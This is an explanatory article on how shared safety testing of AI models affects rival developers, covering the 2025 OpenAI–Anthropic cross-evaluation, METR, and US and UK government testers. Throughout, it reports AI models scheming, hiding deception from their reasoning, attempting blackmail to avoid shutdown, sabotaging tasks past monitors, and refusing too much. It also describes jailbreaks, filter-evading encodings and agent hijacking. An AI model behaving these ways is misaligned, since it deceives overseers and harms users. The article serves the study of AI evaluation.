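# How shared safety testing changes the incentives of rival AI developers

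## What it means for rival developers to share testing

Rival AI developers share testing when the same outside party examines their models or when their models go through a common set of tests. These developers are mostly the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The testers are government institutes, nonprofit research groups, security firms and the operators of public rankings. Some of their tests measure how much a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others probe the safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving that help. Still others check whether a model working on its own cheats or deceives.

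Shared testing is about as old as the current wave of chatbots. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists METR's evaluations of advanced models back to March 2023. The oldest entry covers models from two rivals, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Developers still take part mostly by choice, though laws are starting to require some independent oversight. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

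### One model's path through a test

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and plans to release it in a month. A tester that also examines rivals' models will examine it before the release.

The developer has to decide what access to give the tester. A model already on sale can be tested without the developer's help, because anyone can send it questions through the public interface. *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis' launch article for a public safety ranking, describes testing companies' closed models this way, and METR has tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 with no involvement from the company. Before release, though, the tester needs the developer's consent, and the developer picks the version. Testing whether a model could help design a pathogen may require a version with some safeguards removed, since a tester learns little from a model that refuses every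 question, while testing the safeguards requires them to be in place as they will be for customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes both kinds of access and adds that testers should get only the minimum information necessary.

A developer can also submit internal documents. For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally.

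Arrangements also differ in who chooses the tests. A tester may simply check the developer's work, by re-running its tests or reviewing its reasoning, or it may use its own methods. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first service confirmation and the second robustness, and developers can ask for either. The difference matters a lot when comparing companies, because a tester can confirm that a developer ran its tests correctly without revealing much about how the model would do on the tests a rival faced.

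The tester then runs the tests, but the developer decides how long the tester has with the model and how much it can use it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they often share a single access point with other testers, with a cap on use. A clean result under those conditions is weak evidence of safety, because a patient attacker with a year could find flaws that a tester missed in three days.

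The developer usually sees the results before the public does. In the 2026 pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. A decent reason for this order is that the developer can correct mistakes and fix a dangerous flaw before attackers read about it. It also gives the developer time to prepare its response.

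Terms vary most on who may publish, even between the same two parties. The pilot companies could strike out their own non-public information but could not veto the report, and they received a draft a week ahead as a courtesy. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's internal account of that risk for METR. Anthropic had stronger rights over this review and could redact any part or block publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed about two weeks later. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Rivalry therefore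 limits what the public learns even from a cooperative company.

Finally, the developer can fix any flaw the test found and ask for another test, delay the release, add monitoring, dispute the method, or release the model as it is. A purely voluntary arrangement allows all of these. Testing does sometimes change the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the American and British government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then addressed before release.

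The arrangements in use or under discussion take five forms.

| Form | Who does the testing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal testing | Two developers, each running its own tests on the other's models | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 |
| Government testers | A public institute, by agreement with several developers | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Private evaluators | A nonprofit or a company, usually with the developer's cooperation | METR |
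| Public benchmarks and leaderboards | An outside group that runs the same tests on many released models and ranks them | The Artificial Analysis Safety Index |
| Industry standards body | A body that the developers set up, which may test models itself or set the rules for those who do | The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), still a plan |

SAFA is the newest of these. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

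### Why outside testing has any value

A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but has almost no way to find out whether it would help someone make a nerve agent or behave differently if it could escape supervision. Buyers cannot judge a model's safety before the purchase and, because the worst failures are rare, mostly cannot judge it afterwards either.

A developer's word is not enough to establish that its model is safe. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, and the claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and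 that when companies report good scores on such tests, outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to pass the tests.

Publishing all the evidence would help, but some of it would also help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for letting in outside evaluators, who can use deep access to read what the public cannot and report their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluator, which is easier if the evaluator has no stake in the product.

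Hidden quality also distorts competition. Brundage and colleagues describe the problem as adverse selection, in which a careful developer pays for precautions while a careless one makes the same claims at lower cost. Buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay the careful one more, so over time the market favours whoever spends less. A credible test counters this by showing buyers which developer is more careful.

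Visibility has a limited effect, however, because much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, but only $6 million of that harm would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost business. The developer skips the safeguard, though it would leave society $20 million better off. Now suppose a public test lets customers see which models have the safeguard. If that brings the developer $5 million in extra business, the safeguard is worth $11 million to it, so it adds the safeguard. If it brings only $2 million, the developer still skips it. The test makes the developer account for harm to bystanders only if someone who cares about them, whether a customer, an insurer or a regulator, has leverage over the developer.

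Rival developers also have some incentive to free-ride on each other. All of them benefit from public trust in AI and from what an outside tester teaches the field, so each has some reason to let the others pay for the testing. Brundage and colleagues worry about this when only some companies accept audits, because the responsible companies bear the expense and the public is still exposed to those with the weakest safety practices.

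### What changes when rivals use the same tester

Each company could hire its own examiner. That would answer some of the worries about self-assessment, but outsiders would still get reports that use different methods on different questions. Safety testing looked much like this in 2024. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) noted that comparisons of general ability had become fairly standard, through rankings such as Chatbot Arena, while safety had nothing similar. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models. To address this gap, they tested 24 models on the same five benchmarks.

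By late 2026, readers can compare rival developers' models on the same tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs each new release through the company's own benchmarks. On its test of attacks that seek help with chemical weapons, a single attempt has a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Two consultants using different methods could not have produced that comparison. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes making every score that a company reports at a model's release comparable in this way. Independent groups would run the tests, and developers could submit their private tests for use on other companies' models too.

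Sharing a tester does not guarantee a fair comparison, or any comparison at all. METR took care not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its pilot. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, with their filters in place, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without such filters. The results give a reasonable picture of what a malicious user would meet, but are much less useful for measuring how hard each developer worked on safety.

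Sharing also spreads the cost of testing. Good tests are expensive, and few people can write them. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one popular hacking test would require buying undisclosed software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. It makes little sense for every developer to buy its own set. A tester that works with several companies can also pass lessons between them, such as which safeguards worked.

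Developers who share a tester are also exposed to the same mistakes. Irregular, a security firm, ran hacking tests for several developers, and in the summer of 2026 it emerged that models under test had broken into real computer systems. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular described the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, added Google to the list. Irregular had told all four companies in late July, but they disclosed separately, so the accidents looked unrelated to the public. Four independent testers would probably have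 made different mistakes at different times.

### What a competitor can do

A developer that knows the same tester will examine its rivals can respond by improving its model. It can spend money finding and fixing the weaknesses the test would reveal, in the hope that a better result will win customers or spare it trouble. Brundage and colleagues expect companies that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage. Many contributors to their paper work for organisations that test or audit AI, so this forecast needs evidence from other sources.

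A developer can quietly avoid some or all of a voluntary testing program. METR let every company in its pilot leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, so a company that disliked its private report could have left without the public finding out. A developer can also take part selectively, by submitting only its strongest model or publishing only the flattering results. These tactics don't work against a leaderboard that tests any model on sale.

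A developer that cannot avoid the test can try to game it by raising its score without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. The crudest method is to train the model on the test questions. An executive at Cisco told Axios that this possibility is worth considering when every model scores 95%. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to keep them out of training data, but a developer may still work out what kind of question to expect.

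Rival developers who dislike being compared can agree on a standard that all of them already meet. The public then sees identical certificates, and no developer has to spend anything to pass. But the developers could also agree on a demanding standard, and each might accept an expensive precaution more readily if it knows its competitors have to pay for it too.

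## Rivals testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. A competitor is an unusual examiner. Its researchers know how these models fail from years of watching their own, and they have little reason to flatter a rival. But the company they work for can use whatever else they learn, and it benefits when the rival looks bad. No other such exchange between leading developers has become public, so most of the evidence on reciprocal testing comes from this pilot.

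### How the two companies arranged it

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. All six models were already on sale. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The Claude models can work with reasoning switched on or off.

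Both companies have since replaced these models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, weeks before the results came out. Epoch AI, a research group that ranks models by overall ability, placed o3-pro, a stronger version of o3, first of 121 models at its release in June 2025. It later placed o3-pro 88th of 248. The results are still useful for judging the method, but not for judging current models.

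OpenAI (2025) ran all its tests on Claude over the public API, which any paying developer can use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its model because they would have interfered with the tests, but left in place the refusals it had trained into the model. The exercise therefore measured how the models behaved with those outside safeguards relaxed, which can be much worse than what customers see.

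Each company chose its own tests, mostly ones it already used internally, and made few adjustments for the other's models. They had no common list of questions and no third party to settle disputes over grading. Each wrote a report on its rival, and both published on 27 August.

### What OpenAI found in Claude

The first group of tests concerned the instruction hierarchy, the order in which a model should obey conflicting instructions. Built-in rules come first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. OpenAI hid a password in the business's instructions and sent messages designed to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder test with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also outperformed the others when a user spent several turns coaxing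 the model to break the business's instructions.

Claude did less well on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get forbidden content out of a model. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and wrote about 20 versions of each, for instance by translating it or adding distracting rules. A second model graded each response for harm, and the main score averaged the worst tenth of the attempts. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini.

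OpenAI's researchers then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from the grader. In one prompt, a landlord wanted a polite excuse for turning away families and disabled people. Opus 4 explained the legal criteria for screening tenants and what fair housing law requires, and the grader marked this as a failure. A score based on the worst tenth of answers is very sensitive to such mistakes. With 1,200 attempts, that is 120 answers, so a dozen good ones wrongly graded as fully harmful could lower the score by up to 0.1.

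Some of the weakness was real, though. Both Claude models would answer certain forbidden questions if the user phrased them in the past tense, as if asking about history. o3 mostly resisted this, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were vulnerable to it much more consistently than any of the reasoning models.

The most quoted number was that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in the hallucination tests, which check whether a model invents facts. The OpenAI models nearly always answered, so they got more right and more wrong. On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

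Which company comes out ahead here depends on the scoring. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another answers all of them and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Counting errors favors the first model, while counting correct answers favors the second. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's refusals showed awareness of its own uncertainty, but wrote that they limited its usefulness and recommended giving the problem specific attention. The models had no web search during these tests, and OpenAI noted that they all do extremely well with it.

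The last group of tests checked for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal by deception. OpenAI had built 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator. In one, a supervisor will unlock a restricted tool only if the model promises not to use it, but using it would lead to a much better outcome. Another gives the model an impossible programming task and checks whether it claims to have finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. Average scheming rates stayed below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini did similarly poorly.

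In the transcripts, o3 tended to openly write out its plan to lie, which makes it easier to monitor, while Opus 4 often acted deceptively but avoided any mention of deception in its reasoning. The averages could not show this difference. An outside tester who knew only one company's models might have assumed that company's pattern was universal.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied much more on automated investigators. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's report, describes Claude-based agents that generated thousands of long simulated conversations with the tested models. Another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Researchers also built some scenarios by hand, such as one where a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down.

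The models differed most clearly in how willing they were to cooperate with misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users who wanted to synthesise drugs, develop biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks. A direct request was often enough, or nearly enough. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Opus 4 sometimes cooperated, but it resisted more than the other three OpenAI models.

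Every model showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the worst cases, a model pushed back at first and then came to endorse a simulated user's delusions. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most, so Anthropic's flagship was among the worst performers on Anthropic's own test. All the models would also attempt blackmail when a scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

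Anthropic measured sabotage with a set of tasks called SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to do something harmful without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were generally better at long tasks. After an adjustment for general ability, o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage. Without that adjustment, a comparison between companies can make a developer look more dangerous just for having a more capable model.

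Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than Opus 4 on most of what it measured. It was "not acutely concerned" about the worst cases of sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy with all of them except o3.

Each company also found that the other's model refused too much. OpenAI found that Claude declined factual questions, while Anthropic found that o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals in its extreme scenarios, about 4%, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Both findings can be true because the tests used very different requests. Someone who read only one of the reports would be misled about which company builds the more cautious model.

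### What the design rewarded

OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for exact comparisons, and Anthropic listed several ways its methods might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models. These disclaimers were fair, and it is hard to tell whose models the bias favored.

A company's tests can be unusually hard for its own models. OpenAI's staff had found many of the conflicting-instruction prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and then gave the same prompts to Claude. OpenAI had picked the factual questions because they were difficult for ChatGPT, and it had developed nearly all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. A rival's model can do well on such tests just because nobody has looked for its weak points. OpenAI said this was why it had expected Claude to do well on the conflicting-instruction prompts.

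A company has had time to fix whatever its own tests reveal, and its testing software suits its own models. Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score the conversations. Its text-based setup did not use the API the way OpenAI recommends, which may have made o3 and o4-mini perform worse. Some of its tests also required writing the first words of the model's reply, which OpenAI's API does not let outsiders do.

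Even efforts at fairness could distort the results. In one test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving away answers, then tried to argue it out of this role. OpenAI's models accept developer messages, a type of instruction Claude does not have, so OpenAI left the developer message out to test all the models under the same conditions. When OpenAI put it back, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, so the test without it understated how well OpenAI's models would do in a real product.

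The exercise therefore creates little competitive pressure. A developer that comes out badly can blame mismatched methods, which its rival has already acknowledged. Readers also had trouble finding a simple message in two long technical reports. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had found o3 and o4-mini in line with its own models. But Anthropic had placed o4-mini in the worse group on cooperation with misuse, probably the result a worried customer would care about most.

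Testing models that were already released limited the pressure further. A bad result could not delay a launch, because customers already had the model. It could lead to a fix or a withdrawal, but by the time the results for o3 and GPT-4o came out, OpenAI was offering GPT-5 and could describe the flaws as problems it had already reduced, as it did in the opening paragraph of its report.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have gone easy on each other in their published results, even though a harsh report invites a harsh reply. Anthropic said that OpenAI's models would help plan terrorist attacks, and OpenAI printed examples of Claude deceiving people. Each also said the other's models did better in some areas, which is more believable than the criticism because praising a competitor is against a company's own interest. But both companies were reporting on models near the end of their commercial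 life, and they might behave differently if a bad result could ruin a product launch the following week.

### Whether the exercise changed anything

Most of the lessons OpenAI listed from Anthropic's tests confirmed what it already thought. It wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found "generally align with our own active research priorities". It reported that GPT-5 had improved on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse, and credited part of the misuse improvement to Safe Completions, one of its own training techniques.

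The exercise probably contributed little to those improvements. Anthropic finished testing in early July, and GPT-5 launched about a month later, which left very little time to discover a flaw, retrain a large model and check the result. OpenAI does not name a flaw that it first learned about from Anthropic and then fixed. Without such a case, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was already working on these problems.

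OpenAI's later progress on scheming also came from a collaboration separate from its exchange with Anthropic. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they act. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although rare serious failures remained and the models may partly have learned to recognise tests.

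Anthropic's easiest follow-up to trace is Petri, free software released in October 2025 in which AI agents create test situations for other models. Anthropic wanted its test materials to be public so that others could run such assessments without a deal between developers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a British government test built on Petri. But Anthropic had already published research on auditing agents in July 2025, before the results of the exchange came out, so something like Petri would likely have appeared anyway.

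The exchange seems to have produced knowledge about testing. OpenAI found it useful to see its models tested in scenarios it would not have thought to try, including whistleblowing and conversations about spirituality. It also concluded that standard testing software would make further rounds easier, and suggested that independent evaluators such as the government institutes were well placed to help. But a developer could get most of these benefits from an evaluator that does not compete with it.

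### What a rival can learn by testing

A developer that tests a rival's model learns how it fails. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, compares this to handing a competitor a map of the model's capabilities, guardrails and failures, which trade secret law would normally protect. A salesperson could use this information to win over the rival's customers. The risk is smaller for a model already on sale, because competitors can probe it anyway. It would be much larger for an unreleased model, because even a rough idea of the model's abilities could influence when a competitor launches its own.

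Test material can leak in the opposite direction. When OpenAI tests Claude over Anthropic's API, every question passes through Anthropic's computers. Unless the two have agreed otherwise, Anthropic could keep the questions, work out what OpenAI considers important and train Claude to do well in those areas. A company with good private tests therefore gives a rival useful information by using them on the rival's models.

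Finally, the tester collects the model's answers, which could be used for distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one's answers. The 2025 exercise produced modest amounts of text. OpenAI ran 13 scheming scenarios 100 times each, which gives 1,300 transcripts per model, and its main jailbreak test produced about 1,200 answers. Most of this text shows a model under attack or in a contrived crisis, which is poor material for teaching a general assistant. Reasoning text is more valuable, though, and OpenAI read enough of Opus 4's reasoning to print passages from it. A larger programme that tested every new model would give a dishonest tester much more material.

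The two companies fell out over a closely related problem before they had published. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the GPT-5 launch, and that Anthropic called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms forbid customers to reverse engineer Claude or use it to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

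Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes WIRED's reporting that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing, and safety-related prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI then used the comparisons to adjust its models. After losing access, OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and that it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

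Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". The exception is sensible but difficult to police, because Anthropic can see OpenAI's prompts but not how OpenAI uses the answers. The same prompt about self-harm can serve as a safety test or as product research.

In TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the block was unrelated to the joint exercise. Anthropic had withdrawn access from a different team at OpenAI. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in the same article that he hoped to keep Claude open to OpenAI's safety researchers. Even so, the episode shows how much informal reciprocal testing depends on goodwill. Either company can end it by closing an account, and its commercial staff may have good reasons to do so that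 are unrelated to safety.

### The 2026 agreement that fell through

A contract could deal with some of this, and in 2026 the two companies came close to one, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of that article, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year to test each other's models for vulnerabilities or potential dangers. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and both companies guaranteed that they would not retain the other's data during testing.

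They do not appear to have signed it. Ehsan, relaying an account from *The AI Daily Brief*, wrote in late September that the talks had reached the formal contracting stage before the companies abandoned the deal. This account is third-hand, and neither company's reasons are public.

The promise on data would have reduced the risk of distillation and possibly of leaked test questions. But researchers would still remember what they had seen, and neither company could easily verify that the other had deleted everything. Deleting data also lowers the quality of the tests. In 2025, OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes only by rereading transcripts. A tester that has to delete its transcripts has much less evidence to show if the other company disputes a finding months later.

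Ehsan suggests that liability makes reciprocal testing deals unstable. If a company ignores a rival's written warning and somebody gets hurt, the victim's lawyers have proof that the company knew of the risk. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar testing idea at a conference, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". A company that stays out has no such record. Ehsan concludes that reciprocal testing almost certainly cannot remain voluntary, and that a rule for everyone would remove the disadvantage of going first.

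This explanation has some merit, but it is incomplete. Musk was talking about a company that releases a model after a warning, and the draft agreement covered only models already on sale. A warning about a model on sale does create a record, so a company that kept selling the model unchanged would be exposed to liability. But the company could limit that liability by fixing the flaw promptly, which is the purpose of the warning. Both companies also accepted published criticism from each other in 2025, though no rule required it. Ehsan was writing for investors in Microsoft, which has stakes in both companies, and his account of why the deal failed is conjecture.

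He also worries that if such deals succeed, two dominant companies that certify each other could make competing more expensive for smaller developers while doing little to improve safety. A small developer would have to find a rival willing to test its models, and would have less to offer in return.

No second round had become public by late September 2026, nor had an exchange between any other pair of leading developers, although Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". OpenAI said that month that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies' plan for a standards body grew more concrete that autumn, while reciprocal testing stalled.

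Developers have also continued to test rivals' models without agreeing to an exchange. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several such projects after August 2025. In one, researchers sent more than 300,000 queries to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI to see how they trade off competing values. Another, from July 2026, presents cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified the labels used to monitor AI. The tested company cannot stop such work by withdrawing from an agreement, but the tester has to work through whatever filters are in place, and the rival has not promised to read the results.

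## Government testing agreements with several developers

A government institute does not sell models, so a developer can show it an unreleased one without helping a competitor. The institute can also bring in people with security clearances, who know things about weapons and hacking that a company's staff may not. The United States and Britain both run such institutes, but neither can force a developer to take part.

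The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Most of its published work still carries the name CAISI.

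### The American agreements

The institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted all five major American developers as voluntary participants, though its five did not include Meta.

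NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the main terms. CAISI can test models before public release and continue studying them afterward. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which testers may need because a realistic question about building a weapon can itself contain secrets. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

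NIST expects the agreements to encourage voluntary product improvements and give officials a clear understanding of what the models can do. Neither purpose requires public disclosure, and CAISI has disclosed very little. In its announcement, NIST does not name the models or say how long testers had with each one, what they found, or how often a developer changed something as a result. It explains the renegotiated OpenAI and Anthropic deals only by citing the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI policy. A customer who hears that CAISI tested a model therefore learns that the developer allowed a test, but not what the testers found.

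The government has disclosed even less about a newer scheme. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that led to a framework for voluntary tests of how well advanced models can hack. The White House finished the framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

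Keeping test questions and unfixed flaws secret makes sense, but there is less reason to withhold from the public which companies take part or what happens after a bad result.

CAISI also builds tests with private companies. In October 2026, Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, unveiled DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. The questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could produce a useful material or a harmful one. FedScoop reported that Scale tested about 30 advanced models on them. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

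Scale wrote the DualChem questions and keeps them private. That protection is weaker against Meta, a developer that a government might want to test, because Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

### Britain and the international network

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of advanced models since 2023. Like CAISI, it gets unreleased models only when developers consent, and the detailed terms are no better known. But it is more willing than CAISI to publish results for rival American developers side by side.

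Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's hacking suite has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology site. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in two of ten attempts. No model completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. Both developers have since released stronger models.

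This comes close to a public ranking, but one poorly suited to encouraging safety. The score measures what a model can do, so a developer cannot improve its position by being more careful. Some customers will even see a high hacking score as a reason to choose a model, since one that finds flaws quickly can also help fix them.

The two institutes have worked together since 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. A developer that works with both at once can avoid setting up access twice. The two teams can also catch each other's errors, though they may make some of the same ones.

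A wider network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. For its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers checked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, a tendency to invent facts, and performance in several languages. Anyone could download Llama, so the institutes needed no access agreement. Later rounds covered more languages and AI agents. The network has mainly tried to get consistent results from different countries' tests, which puts little pressure on any developer.

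### Flaws that government testers found

OpenAI described the clearest case in September 2025. CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product in which the model operates a web browser and other software for the user, and had found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI's testers got around those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while it works. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

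Anthropic reported a similar experience the same month. Testers from the two institutes had found a way to encode harmful conversations so that the filters around Claude did not recognise them. Anthropic decided to restructure the safeguards instead of blocking only that trick, because the same weakness would have let other tricks through.

These cases are stronger evidence that outside testing leads to fixes than anything from the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. But the companies themselves published these cases, and they had good reason to pick ones in which the problem was fixed. Outsiders don't know how many of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations uncovered a serious problem, or how many of those problems the developer left unfixed.

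### Chinese models that nobody submitted

CAISI is much more open about Chinese models. The AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate the most advanced ones and publish the results. CAISI needs no agreement for this, because Chinese developers publicly release the weights of most of their leading models.

Its first such report, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions than agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious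 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The method is easiest to follow in a later report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, for which CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
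| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
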